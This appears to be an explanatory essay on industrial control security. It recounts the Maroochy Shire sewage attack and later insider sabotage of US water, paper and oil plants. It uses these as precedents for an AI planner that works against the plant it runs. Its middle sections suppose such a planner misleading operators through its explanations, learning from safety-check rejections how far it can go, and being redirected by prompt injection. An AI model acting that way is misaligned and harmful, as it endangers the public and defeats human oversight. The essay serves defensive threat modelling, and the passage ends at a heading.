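# Maroochy Shire, Stuxnet and other attacks from trusted positions as precedents for an AI planner that turns against the plant it runs

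## Industrial control loops and what it means to be trusted inside one

An industrial control system is the equipment and software that runs a physical process. It measures the process, compares the measurement with the value operators want, and operates pumps, valves, heaters or circuit breakers to reduce the difference. Water and sewage networks, power grids, refineries and assembly lines all depend on such systems. Engineers call them operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from office computing, because a wrong number in one of these systems can burn out a motor or spill sewage into a creek.

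Several well-documented attacks on plants of this kind came from people or programs that already had a place inside the system. In 2000, a former employee of the contractor that installed the equipment caused sewage spills in Maroochy Shire, Australia. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while operators saw normal readings. Security practitioners already consider who might attack a plant from inside, and some people now include the AI planner, the component that chooses goals or sequences of actions and passes them to lower-level controllers. How well the old cases serve as precedents depends on what each attacker gained from being inside, and a small plant is enough to show the possible advantages.

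### The parts of a pumping station

A sewage pumping station at the low point of a suburb is run by a control loop. Sewage flows by gravity into a concrete well, and a pump lifts it into a pipe towards the treatment works. A level sensor converts the depth in the well into an electrical signal. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer in a cabinet above ground, reads that signal continually. It starts the pump when the depth reaches 2.0 metres and stops it when the depth falls to 0.8 metres, and both thresholds are stored in its program. The pump is the actuator, the part that turns the controller's commands into movement. The sensor, controller and actuator together form the loop, which runs whether or not anyone is watching.

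The two levels are setpoints. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines a setpoint as the input that fixes the desired value of whatever the loop controls. It adds that a person can set this input by hand or a program can set it automatically. An AI planner can be the program that sets it.

A utility may own a hundred such stations, so its operators monitor them from a control centre through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. The SCADA server polls each station for readings at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples). It stores and displays the readings, and can send back a new setpoint or a direct command to the pump. An engineering workstation, often an ordinary computer running the manufacturer's software, has deeper access because it can replace the PLC's program.

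The last part is the station's protection system, which does nothing in normal operation. A float switch hangs higher up the well, and if the sewage reaches it, the switch starts a standby pump and sounds a siren. Refineries and chemical plants use a larger version, the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves, and takes the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, according to NIST, though some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device.

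Most of these parts act on a signal from another part without checking it against a second source. The PLC treats the sensor's signal as the level. The SCADA server records whatever the PLC reports, and an operator ten kilometres away sees the well only as a number on a screen. In the other direction, the PLC accepts setpoints from the SCADA server and programs from the engineering workstation. Only the float switch is outside this chain. It provides an independent measurement, which in later sections means a reading that reaches people or a protective device by a path the suspected actor cannot alter.

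Suppose the well has a floor area of 10 square metres, sewage arrives at 20 litres a second, and the well overflows at 3.5 metres. With the pump off, the level rises 12 centimetres a minute, and the well overflows about twelve and a half minutes after the pump should have started. At one reading a minute, the operators get about a dozen readings in that time, which is plenty to notice that something is wrong if the readings are true.

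The messages between these parts are often easy to forge. In its basic form Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many plants still use, sends a device address, a code for the action, some data and, on serial lines, a checksum. The checksum detects transmission errors but doesn't identify the sender. A device that receives a well-formed message acts on it. "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level," NIST warns, which lets someone replay, modify or invent messages. Kayan, Rana and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity of Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, rate authentication as "barely available" in OT. Their comparison suggests that the weakness lasts because equipment stays in service for more than twenty years and is hard to update. In February 2026 MeriTalk, a US trade publication, reported on guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which said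 that secure versions of the protocols had been available for over two decades but most of the industry had not adopted them.

Authentication would stop a stranger with a radio or a cable, but would do much less against someone whose messages are genuine. A signature on an order to stop the pump proves that the order came from the control room, but not that stopping the pump is a good idea.

### Four powers

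"Insider" is too coarse a word for comparing cases, because a night-shift operator, a radio contractor and malware on an engineer's laptop are all inside in different ways. Here, a trusted position means a place in the system that gives an actor some combination of knowledge of the plant, authority to command it, and influence over what others see. Some attackers also gain the ability to reprogram the protection system.

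| Power | What it means at the pumping station | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the plant | Knowing the setpoints, the time to overflow, and which alarm sounds first | Engineers, experienced operators, contractors |
| Authority to command | Sending a stop order or a new start level that the PLC accepts | Operators, the SCADA server, the engineering workstation |
| Influence over what others see | Changing the level that reaches the PLC, the screen or the log | Whoever maintains the sensors, the PLC program or the SCADA software |
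| Reprogramming the protection system | Nothing, if the float switch is hard-wired; switching off the high-level response, if a programmable device reads the float | Safety engineers |

NIST's list of threat events includes theft of operational information, manipulation of control, spoofed reporting messages and loss of safety. These four match the powers described above fairly closely, though NIST does not arrange them this way, and all are recognised ways for a plant to come to harm.

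How these powers combine matters more. Someone who can command the plant but doesn't know how it works can send orders more or less at random, and many of those will only annoy the operators. With that knowledge, the same person can choose a wet night and the station nearest the creek. The operators still have their dozen readings, however, and can send a crew. If the attacker can also change what the screen shows, the operators can no longer rely on those readings, and only the float switch is left to prevent an overflow. If the attacker can disable the response to the float switch as well, the operators may first learn of the overflow when a resident telephones.

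Nobody can remotely reprogram a float switch wired straight to a pump, because it has no program. A digital safety controller can do far more, but someone can change its program. Many of these controllers therefore have a physical key switch, and NIST advises plants to leave the key in the "Run" position except while an engineer is programming the device.

### Where an AI planner sits

An AI planner sits above the controllers and chooses their setpoints, a job otherwise done by an operator or a supervisory program. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, finds that this kind of layered design is dominant in robotics. In this design, a large language model (LLM) breaks a goal stated in ordinary words into skills the robot already has, and other software handles the movement.

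Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built a version for process plants and tested it in simulation. One of their two plants is a stirred chemical reactor, in which three conventional loops hold the inlet flow, the liquid level and the temperature. Each loop runs on a PID controller, the workhorse of process control, which in its textbook form computes

u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt, with e = r − y.

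Here y is the measured value, r is the setpoint, e is the error between them, and u is the command to the valve or pump. The three constants weight the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The LLM supplies r, and the controllers compute u.

That role is less modest than it sounds, because only the difference between r and y enters the formula. Raising the temperature setpoint by five degrees therefore moves the cooling valve exactly as much as making the thermometer read five degrees low. The operator can see a changed setpoint on the screen, whereas a false reading hides the heat.

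The planner starts when a monitoring program, which contains no LLM, reports a fault such as a cooling valve stuck shut. One LLM agent reads an extract from a database of plant knowledge and picks a route back to an acceptable operating state. A second agent turns the route into on-off commands or new setpoints. A simulator then predicts the effects of the proposal, and a mostly rule-based check compares them with the plant's operating limits and its interlocks, the conditions that block dangerous actions. A failed proposal goes back to the LLM with the reason it failed. If the planner finds no acceptable plan in the time allowed, a separate safety system takes over.

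In the second simulated plant, a unit of four tanks for mixing liquids, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. Both models are small and by now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current planner could do. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only half of the runs with a worn pump, because it had the authority to act and kept switching on the main pump in addition to the equipment that the recovery plan called for. It did not leave out a required actuator in any run.

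Of the four powers, knowledge is the one this planner has most fully. Its database covers how the equipment connects, what each piece does, the equations of the process, and the limits and interlocks, which is probably more than any one operator remembers. It has the authority to command, but a setpoint reaches the controllers only after the check approves it. It cannot reprogram the protection system as long as it has no access to the fallback.

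The planner's most easily overlooked power is its influence over what others see. It cannot change a sensor reading, but it writes explanations for the operators, and Vyas and colleagues list readable explanations among the reasons for using an LLM. An operator who judges a new setpoint by the planner's explanation relies on the planner for both the proposal and the case for accepting it.

Other designs divide control differently. In an experiment by Song and colleagues (2023), which Vyas and colleagues describe, an LLM adjusted a building's heating and cooling at each time step, with no supervisory layer in between. In Xia's *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), LLM agents turn a user's task into calls on production equipment. The calls pass through a digital twin, a software counterpart that exchanges data with the physical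 system. The agents also perceive the equipment through the twin, so a false reading there would mislead the planner as easily as a false screen misleads a person. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) uses a second learned model to check the planner's proposals by predicting their physical effect, whereas Vyas and colleagues rely mainly on rules. Its planner was tested on data from a water-treatment testbed.

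All of this is research. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other agencies co-wrote, places LLMs mostly in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A planner there has information about the plant but no authority to command it. The guidance also tells owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and says LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

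### The planner as a suspect

Security standards start from a list of possible attackers. IEC 62443, the international series on security for industrial automation and control systems, calls for plant owners, integrators and equipment makers to match their protection to the kind of attacker they expect. The adversaries listed in NIST's 2023 guide are all people or organisations: criminal groups, hackers, insiders, nations, terrorists and the operators of hijacked computer networks. A planner that sent harmful setpoints would have to be classed as a software failure, or perhaps grouped with operator errors such as typing 100 instead of 10, but neither category allows for software that chooses its actions to suit a goal.

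More recent work treats the planner as a distinct actor whose requests need checking, though none of it predicts that planners will turn saboteur. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) treats AI agents as one of four types of actor, with their own level of trust, and lists as a threat agents that write to systems beyond their intended scope. To prevent this, it has the agent hand the action to a playbook, a procedure fixed in advance, instead of making the change itself. CISA wants logs to identify AI systems separately from users and ordinary machines. According to a second-hand account in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), French and German cybersecurity agencies recommend "zero trust" for AI agents, which means that a component does not get access automatically because it is inside the network.

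From here on, an adversarial planner means one whose commands work against its operators. The cause may be outside manipulation, for instance through prompt injection, where the model treats text it reads as data as an instruction. It may also be an intruder who takes over the planner's software or credentials, or aims that the model acquired in training. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control requires both a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention and subsystems whose goals agree well enough with the goals above them. On this account, all three causes break the second requirement, so the operators have lost control even if the sensors, controllers and pumps all work correctly.

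The definition leaves out honest mistakes, such as GPT-4o-mini's surplus pump. A mistake may harm the plant as much as an attack, but a mistaken planner and an adversarial one respond differently to being caught. When the check designed by Vyas and colleagues rejects a plan, it returns the limit that the plan broke, so that the next attempt can respect it. A mistaken planner can use this to find a safe plan, but an adversarial planner would learn from the same message exactly how far it could go.

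## The Maroochy Shire sewage attack of 2000: what the court record shows

Maroochy Shire was a rural district of some 120,000 residents, about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, Australia. In early 2000 its new sewage control system began to malfunction. Pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms failed to reach the control centre. A jury later found that Vitek Boden, who had supervised the system's installation, had been sending it commands without permission.

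In their 2008 paper *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss call the Maroochy attack the first widely known example of someone maliciously breaking into a control system. Abrams worked at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and Weiss was a control-systems consultant. Their detailed narrative follows the criminal case and is more reliable than their opening summary, which repeats some of the press coverage and in places contradicts the narrative.

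### The radio network and its site supervisor

The shire's 880 kilometres of sewers and 142 pumping stations carried an average of 35 million litres of sewage a day. At each station the contractor, Hunter Watertech, had installed a PDS Compact 500, a small computer that did the job of the PLC in the earlier example. It sent readings and alarms to two monitoring computers over a private analogue radio network with repeater stations, and received commands over the same network.

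Each station identified itself by a number in its messages, and the network could not check whether the number was true. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) adds that in a standard system of this kind, staff can control every station from the control room or through the access point at a single station. Anyone with a station computer, the right software and a suitable radio therefore had much the same control over the stations as the control room did. The alarms travelled over the same radio network as the commands, so they did not provide an independent measurement.

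Boden was Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project for about two years. He resigned on 3 December 1999 after falling out with the company, and asked the council for a job at about the same time. The council told him to enquire again later, then turned him down when he did so in January 2000.

He still had the means to reach the network. When police eventually searched his car, they found a two-way radio of the type the council used, a laptop, a PDS Compact 500, and the leads to connect them. The laptop contained a program that Hunter Watertech had written to change the settings of station computers. According to trial evidence, a computer needed this program to get into the sewerage system, and the program had no other practical use.

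### Finding a person behind the faults

According to Idaho National Laboratory, staff had never recorded more than three or four faults a day until late January 2000, when the number rose sharply. Pumps ran without stopping or shut off without an alarm, whole stations locked up, settings changed, and heavy radio traffic caused communication failures.

Nobody suspected an attack, which is understandable with a system so new. Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the shire's water supply and sewage at the time, later observed that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. He presented his analysis in closed meetings, and Abrams and Weiss report it second-hand. *Utility hack led to security overhaul* (Crawford, 2006) reported from a conference that Mark Tripcony, the utility's operations coordinator, also remembered early theories of interference from a neighbouring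 SCADA system and of badly implemented software.

Hunter Watertech came back, reinstalled all the software and checked the system thoroughly, while operators inspected pipes and valves at the stations. The faults continued, although reinstalling the software should have fixed any corrupted program. Stringfellow noted that station settings kept changing in ways that the system could not have produced automatically, which pointed to someone outside. The engineers had almost no way to test this idea, because the system displayed simple messages such as "pump running" or "tank full" and kept no log of commands sent by radio.

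In early February Hunter Watertech installed a program to record all signals and messages on the network. Its employee Mr Yager led the investigation and found that the messages corrupting the system seemed to come from pumping station 14. He went to the station, which was working properly and showed no signs of tampering. Yager concluded that a second PDS Compact 500 somewhere on the network was using station 14's number.

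Yager then changed the real station's number from 14 to 3, so any message that still arrived as 14 had to be false. The network still could not verify a sender, so this check would work only as long as the intruder didn't know about the change.

On 16 March the faults returned, and Yager found he was exchanging messages with the false station 14. He altered his program to exclude its messages, which worked for a while. Then the intruder briefly shut Yager's computer out of the network and got round the trap by sending under the number 1. From the trap, the engineers could tell that someone was impersonating a station, but not who or where that person was. To set the same trap at every station, they would have had to renumber the whole network and keep the new numbers secret.

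Tripcony told Crawford a different story of how the attack was recognized. At about 11 p.m. one night, a systems engineer was changing the settings of some pumping stations and saw someone changing them back. This went on for half an hour. Tripcony gave no date, and the two stories may well describe different nights. In both, someone responded to the engineers' actions in real time, which is hard to explain as a fault.

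Idaho National Laboratory treats 16 March as the day the council and its contractor understood that they were under attack. The laboratory dates the first unusual faults to 57 days earlier.

### The spill, and what it cost

In the same timeline, the spill came ten days later, on 26 March. By then the engineers knew they had an intruder and had a log of the false messages, but could not keep the intruder out. The central computer had lost proper control of the stations. The council sent workers around the shire to run pumps by hand, but they could not keep up. One station overflowed, and raw sewage ran along more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal.

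The usual figure for the volume spilled is 800,000 litres, or about half an hour of the shire's average flow. The single pumping station in the earlier example, which received 20 litres a second, would take eleven hours to receive that much. Unless the Maroochy station was much larger, it must have overflowed for a good part of a day.

Press accounts inflated the figure of 800,000 litres. Smith (2001), in *Hacker jailed for revenge sewage attacks*, a report for The Register on the day of the sentence, gave it as "millions of litres". Crawford's article also gives millions of litres in the edition on the Computerwoche site, but another edition gives millions of gallons, nearly four times as much. OODA Loop (2004), which reproduced part of an Australian newspaper article, gives hundreds of thousands of litres over two months, which fits the 800,000 figure. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* (2023),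 an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also gives 800,000 litres, but it adds little support because every line cites the same reference and much of the wording matches Abrams and Weiss.

The sources also differ on where the sewage went. Smith's report mentions parks, rivers and the grounds of a Hyatt hotel, and quotes an environmental official who described dead marine life and black creek water. Abrams and Weiss repeat all of this in their summary, but their detailed narrative describes only one overflow. Idaho National Laboratory traces that sewage to the drain and the canal. Smaller spills may have occurred elsewhere, but the single overflow is better documented.

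Repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security cost the council A$176,000, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than A$500,000 to fix the problems. The last intrusion was on 23 April, but the problems had compounded so badly that faults did not fall back to their normal level until October.

Tripcony said that the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute Maroochy Water Services, so the utility had to "let it slip" to the authorities that it believed someone had hacked it. It was natural to blame the utility at first, since the sewage was running out of its own station.

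### The arrest

On 23 April, between about 7.30 and 9 p.m., someone using pumping station 4's number disabled the alarms at four stations. Police stopped Boden's car at around 10 p.m. and found a PDS Compact 500 inside, set to the same number.

Abrams and Weiss give two explanations for the stop. In their summary, Boden "coincidentally got caught" when a policeman pulled him over for a traffic violation, but in their narrative he was already under suspicion and surveillance. According to Tripcony in Crawford's article, the utility had hired private investigators, who knew Boden's car and watched the bridges and overpasses between the Sunshine Coast and Brisbane. When they saw him, they alerted the police, who chased him and ran him off the road.

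The surveillance is much easier to believe than the coincidence, since both the narrative drawn from the court case and the utility's officer support it. The chase is less certain. Tripcony was speaking nearly six years later, and he said the intruder appeared at about 6.30 in the morning, whereas the case study puts the last intrusion in the evening. Idaho National Laboratory places the stop near one of the network's radio repeater stations and does not mention a chase.

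### The trial and the appeals

The evidence that Abrams and Weiss list against Boden is much stronger than Crawford's account, in which the grounds for charges were slim until a cheap handmade cable gave him away. The serial number of the PDS Compact 500 identified it as a device that should have been in Hunter Watertech's possession, and the radio's serial numbers matched a delivery docket from Hunter Watertech's supplier. Someone had set the radio to the frequencies of the council's repeater stations. A police computer expert testified, without challenge, that the configuration program had run at least 31 times between 7 and 19 April, and had last run at 9.31 p.m. on the night of the arrest. The laptop's start-up and shut-down times were consistent with the attacks in Yager's log.

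Boden told the police that everything in the car was his and that he used the computer for study, letters and the family business. He later wrote to ask for it all back.

At the trial, Boden argued that system malfunctions or mistakes by council employees could have produced some of the messages. His best evidence was a set of identical messages sent on one day under three different numbers, 000, 099 and 004. The prosecution attributed only the messages from 004 to him. He suggested that if innocent causes could explain the messages from the other two numbers, they might also explain those from 004.

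Two engineers answered him. A Mr Lewer, who had been Hunter Watertech's project engineer on the installation for a time, said that the configuration program had generated all three. He thought that people trying to repair the damage had sent the messages from 000 and 099. Yager agreed, identified those people as maintenance staff, and said that a different person had definitely sent the messages from 004. So the repair crews were using the same program as the attacker. Nobody could tell them apart by the content of a message, and any sender could choose the number attached to it. The station computer from Boden's car, which had its number set to 4, connected the 004 messages to him.

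Yager and Lewer had both worked for the company that installed the system, and the main alternative to sabotage was that the company had installed it badly. Their evidence therefore calls for some caution, although other technical experts agreed that a person had caused the malfunctions, and the equipment in the car was physical evidence that didn't depend on expert opinion. The claim that the trouble stopped with the arrest is also weaker than it sounds. Abrams and Weiss report evidence that the problems associated with the attack ceased then, but faults stayed above normal until October. Both can be true if the intrusions ended but their after-effects continued.

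The evidence is also thinner for the early weeks. Most of the software on Boden's laptop was reloaded on 28 February, and the configuration program was installed on 29 February, perhaps not for the first time. Abrams and Weiss give 9 February as the start of the offences in one place, but elsewhere say the jury convicted him on counts covering intrusions from about 28 February. Idaho National Laboratory says he was inside the system from January. The January date is plausible, given when the faults increased and when the council refused him a job, but it is an inference that goes beyond what the jury decided.

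On 31 October 2001 the court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. The press often describes the verdict as 30 charges of computer hacking. Queensland Judgments, which records the history of the state's cases, gives a breakdown:

| Offence | Convictions at trial |
|---|---|
| Using a restricted computer without consent, intending to cause detriment or damage | 26 |
| The same offence, causing detriment of more than $5,000 | 1 |
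| Wilfully and unlawfully causing serious environmental harm | 1 |
| Stealing | 2 |

Boden appealed, arguing that the evidence did not entitle the jury to convict him. On 10 May 2002 the Queensland Court of Appeal, in *R v Boden* [2002] QCA 164, allowed the appeal in part. It set aside the convictions on six of the computer counts (21 to 26) but left the sentence unchanged. On 25 June 2003 the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal because the application raised only questions of fact.

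Abrams and Weiss write that the appeal was "rejected" on 21 March 2002, but they are wrong about the result, and their date does not match the official date of the decision. (The court may have heard the argument in March.) Correcting this does not change the main account, in which Boden has 24 convictions, including the one for environmental harm, but it does affect how precisely the attacks can be counted. Smith reported at least 46 attempts to take control of the system in March and April, which Abrams and Weiss changed to at least 46 occasions on which Boden drove around issuing commands. The courts upheld 21 computer convictions.

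The motive is also in dispute. Abrams and Weiss believe that Boden wanted to get even with the council and his former employer. According to the newspaper article that OODA Loop reproduced, he wanted the council to hire him as a consultant to clean up the pollution he was causing. Revenge is the more common account and fits the refusal in January, but nothing in the physical evidence rules out the other motive.

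### An insider who had already left

Smith also wrongly reports that Boden was working for the installer at the time of the attacks, the error that matters most for a study of trusted positions. Boden had resigned nearly three months before the laptop evidence begins. Abrams and Weiss point out that he had never worked for the council, although they still call him the "ultimate insider".

The label fits Boden's knowledge of the system. Yager and others testified that the intruder knew it in more detail than even the council's technical staff were likely to. The label does not fit his authority, which had ended in December. He relied instead on stolen equipment, and the stations carried out his commands because they could not distinguish his computer from a real station.

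He had only partial influence over what others saw. He could suppress alarms and send false reports, and according to Tripcony he once turned off every alarm in the system. But he never convinced the operators that the network was healthy. They could see that it was failing but were wrong about the reason. Abrams and Weiss describe alarms at the stations but no protection device that would act without the station computer, so the case offers no evidence on what happens when an attacker reprograms such a device.

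Boden was also easier to expose because his authority had ended. Yager did not need to judge whether a command from the false station 14 would harm the pumps, because no command from it was legitimate. A serving operator or an AI planner is entitled to send commands, so investigators would have to show that the commands were harmful and that the harm was deliberate.

A single prosecution proves that such attacks are possible but cannot show how common they are, and the ones that reach court are probably unusual. Boden kept returning for weeks after Hunter Watertech had started logging, and he drove around with the equipment in his car. If he had caused one overflow in January and stopped, it would probably have been recorded as a fault in new software.

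### Warning signs and missing controls

Idaho National Laboratory divided the attack into 24 steps and counted 94 signs that somebody might have observed. Sixteen of these date from before the faults led to an investigation, and the laboratory rates three of them as easy to notice. The early signs included stock missing from Hunter Watertech's stores and Boden's car near operational sites. Others, such as strange radio traffic, would have been visible only in a log, and no log existed yet.

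The counts are less exact than they look. The laboratory lists how Boden got in separately for January, March and April, so the total of 94 includes some signs more than once. All 16 early signs date from before 9 February, the earliest date Abrams and Weiss give for any offence, so they depend on the inference that Boden was the January intruder and used the same equipment. A car near a pumping station also means little to someone with no reason to suspect the driver.

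At the next step on the laboratory's list, the pumps began to behave abnormally. There were eight signs of this, six of which the laboratory rates as easy to notice. Staff did notice and spent weeks looking for an installation fault, but they had no record of commands with which to test that innocent explanation.

Abrams and Weiss asked which of the security controls in NIST's Special Publication 800-53 might have prevented or softened the attack. They used the revision of December 2007, which included guidance for industrial systems. The catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for other organisations, so Maroochy Shire never had to follow it. Abrams and Weiss say that their purpose was to draw lessons, not to criticise anyone. They matched Boden's actions to families of controls, and the matches include the following.

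| What Boden did | Control family | What controls in that family call for |
|---|---|---|
| Stole equipment | Media protection | Only authorised people can get at the organisation's storage media and portable devices |
| Issued radio commands | Access control; identification and authentication | The system verifies users and devices before they connect, and wireless links have authentication and encryption |
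| Used the numbers of real stations | Access control | The system enforces what each account may do |
| Sent false data and instructions | System and information integrity | Staff monitor the system for attacks and unauthorised use |

Abrams and Weiss also found gaps that had little to do with radio. Neither the council nor Hunter Watertech had any security policy or procedures, staff were not trained to recognise an attack, and there was no emergency plan. The contract between the two organisations was also inadequate on security. The council's hiring rules did not cover Boden because he was never its employee, so they recommend that contracts extend such rules to a supplier's staff, including the procedures for when someone leaves. That seems the most specific lesson of the case, since nobody made sure that Boden's access ended when he resigned.

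A control matched to one of Boden's actions might not have stopped it. Abrams and Weiss acknowledge this for one example, a 2006 US government policy that called for encryption on portable computers. They judge that it would have made almost no difference here, because Boden had reloaded the software himself and the attack did not involve disclosing data. Device authentication looks more promising, but he was carrying a genuine station computer, so much would have depended on whether anyone had cancelled its credentials.

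The people who ran the system drew lessons from the attack. Stringfellow wanted SCADA systems to record every access to a device and every command, especially those involving remote sites. He also recommended encryption, firewalls, anti-virus software, training and regular audits. Crawford reported that Maroochy Water Services spent more than $55,000 on changing the locks at its pumping stations and introduced strict key control and more auditing. New locks make it harder to steal a station computer, but they don't block commands sent by radio, which is how Boden sent his.

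Stringfellow also thought that insider attacks are very difficult to protect against, and Abrams and Weiss end up with a similar view. Early in their analysis they state that the NIST controls address all of Boden's malicious activities, but in their conclusion they accept that "a determined, knowledgeable adversary such as Vitek Boden could potentially defeat these controls".

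## Other attackers who used an operator's or contractor's access

Boden needed a stolen station computer and a radio to get into the sewage network, but most of the insiders who later attacked American plants needed only an internet connection and access they still had from the job. They did less physical damage than he did, but there are enough of them to show that Maroochy was not an isolated case.

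### Access that nobody cancelled

Wyatt Travnichek worked for a year at Post Rock Rural Water District in Kansas, which supplies more than 1,500 retail customers and ten wholesale ones, and resigned in January 2019. His job included logging in remotely after hours to monitor the plant, according to the indictment, *United States of America v. Wyatt Travnichek* (2021), filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. On the evening of 27 March 2019, someone used the remote login to shut down the plant and turn off one of its filters. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, announced in *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (2021) that investigators had traced the login to Travnichek's phone and established that he had it with him at the time. He told investigators he had been drunk and remembered nothing of that night.

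The intrusion took no technical skill. Staff shared one set of credentials for the remote-desktop program and a pass code for the control software, and Idaho National Laboratory found that nobody changed them when Travnichek left. He therefore kept the knowledge and the authority to command the plant that he had as an employee. He had no known influence over what others saw, but the laboratory could not say how long staff took to discover the shutdown and restart the plant. The utility said that customers' water was unaffected.

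The laboratory counted 56 signs that staff might have observed before the shutdown and rated 48 of them as easy to notice. It sorted the signs under four techniques, but all four describe the same login from the same phone, so the count makes the utility look more careless than it may have been. The laboratory also judged that the login was unlikely to look suspicious, because several authorised people used the account and the program was part of normal business. The plant may well have recorded the login, but it would have looked like a colleague checking the plant after hours.

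On 14 February 2014, Georgia-Pacific dismissed Brian Johnson, the systems administrator at its paper mill in Port Hudson, Louisiana, and had him escorted from the site. A few hours later, an attack on the mill's computers came from an address assigned to Johnson, according to an FBI affidavit described in *Former Systems Administrator Charged With Intentionally Damaging Computers* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Louisiana, 2015). The mill had repeated system failures over the following days. Johnson got in through his previous accounts, according to *Angry revenge hacker case a cautionary tale* in the trade newsletter Paper Money.

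When FBI agents searched Johnson's home on 27 February, they saw a live connection to the company on the computer screen. He pleaded guilty, and the judge found that he had carried out a series of intrusions and caused a loss of more than $1.1 million. The judge sentenced him to 34 months in prison, as the same office announced in *Former Systems Administrator Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into Industrial Facility*.

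The attack damaged the control and quality-control systems for making paper towels. "Things that were automatic were completely shut down," a spokeswoman for the mill told the Associated Press (2017). Johnson worked in information technology. His control of the computers was enough to disrupt production, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he needed an engineer's knowledge of papermaking.

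### Access that the contractor had built

An employer can cancel only the access it knows about. Mario Azar was a contractor who helped set up a system that Pacific Energy Resources, a Californian oil company, used to link its offices to its offshore platforms and monitor for leaks. He left in May 2008 after the company declined to hire him permanently. He had created several user accounts on the system and allegedly went on using them after he left, according to Computerwoche's *IT contractor indicted for sabotaging computer system*.

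The leak-detection system went offline for a time, according to Packet Storm's *Feds Hacker Disabled Offshore Oil Platforms Leak Detection System*. No oil leaked, according to *Upland Man Indicted for Allegedly Damaging Computer Systems* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, 2009), which does not explain how the company discovered the intrusion. Computerwoche reported Azar's guilty plea that September, in *Contractor pleads guilty to SCADA tampering*. The system monitored the oil but did not control it, so Azar's attack only deprived operators of information, which would have mattered a great deal if a pipe had failed in the same period.

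Rambler Gallo worked for a private contractor, maintaining the instruments and PLCs at the water plant in Discovery Bay, California, a town of about 15,000 people. He had full access to the SCADA system. The contractor kept the control network off the internet for security, but a laptop at the plant could reach it. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Rambler Gallo* (2023), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Gallo installed the remote-control program TeamViewer on that laptop and on his own computer. He resigned on 9 December 2020. On 15 and 16 January 2021 he connected from his own computer and uninstalled the software that monitored water pressure, filtration and chemical levels.

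Prosecutors alleged that Gallo then switched off the servers (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery Bay Water Treatment Facility*, 2023). He pleaded guilty and received six months of home confinement, three years of probation and an order to pay $44,250 (St. Clair, *Technician whose actions threatened safety of Discovery Bay's water supply sentenced*, 2024).

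Of the former workers in these American cases, Gallo probably had the most power. He knew the plant, could command it, and had calibrated the instruments everyone else relied on. He used that power crudely, by deleting the monitoring software, which his former colleagues were bound to notice. Someone in his position could have tried to falsify a reading instead. *A tale of two cities water attacks*, an article in the trade publication Control Global, argues that network monitoring could not have found the attack before the deletion, because Gallo used legitimate tools.

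The press may have reported this attack two years before the indictment. SiliconANGLE's *Hacker allegedly tried to poison San Francisco Bay Area water supply* (2021) relayed an NBC News story about an unnamed hacker who had used a former employee's TeamViewer account at a Bay Area plant on 15 January. The date, region and method all match Gallo's case, so this is probably the same attack, although no official seems to have confirmed it. The alleged poisoning attempt consisted of deleting programs used to treat the water. The attack was discovered the next day and caused no failures, according to an intelligence report quoted by Water Online (2021).

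Gary Simon, a former contractor at the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, was one of two people who knew an administrator's password there. Two months after leaving in 2018, he logged in, and operators lost access to their logs for two or three hours, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Ex-contractor illegally accesses Strategic Petroleum Reserve computers*.

### An attacker still on the staff

All these people, like Boden, had lost their authority by the time they attacked. Robert Bullock is a rarer kind of defendant because he still worked for the water department in Stoughton, Massachusetts, when he acted, according to Boston 25 News' *Former Stoughton town worker charged with tampering with town water supply*. On the evening of 29 November 2022, he went into a pumping station in the town and turned off the pump that adds chlorine to the drinking water.

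Bullock did not need a computer. The building was locked and fenced, with no signs of forced entry, and the town manager concluded that only someone with access to the chlorine and alarm systems, and knowledge of them, could have done it. According to CBS News's *Man pleads guilty to tampering with drinking water supply in Massachusetts town*, the manager also wrote that someone had apparently disabled the alarm that sounds when the pump stops. Boston 25 News instead described the allegation as a failure to set an alarm. In either version, Bullock could stop the pump and had some influence over what colleagues would learn.

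Workers found the pump off the next day and suspected an insider, according to the Miami Herald's *Worker tampers with MA town's drinking supply by unleashing untreated water*. The town said workers restarted the pump before chlorine levels had been low long enough to endanger anyone. Prosecutors said that insufficiently disinfected water did enter the system, which is consistent with the town's statement.

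Bullock first told the FBI that he had not been at the station that evening. A month later he denied "knowingly" turning off the pump. That defence would be hopeless for an intruder, but a water worker has reasons to be near a chlorine pump and might switch it off by mistake. Bullock eventually pleaded guilty. The government asked for a year and a day in prison, but the court sentenced him to time served, about one day, and three years of supervised release (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Former Stoughton Water Department Employee Sentenced for Tampering With Drinking Water*, 2025).

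### Outsiders at the operators' consoles

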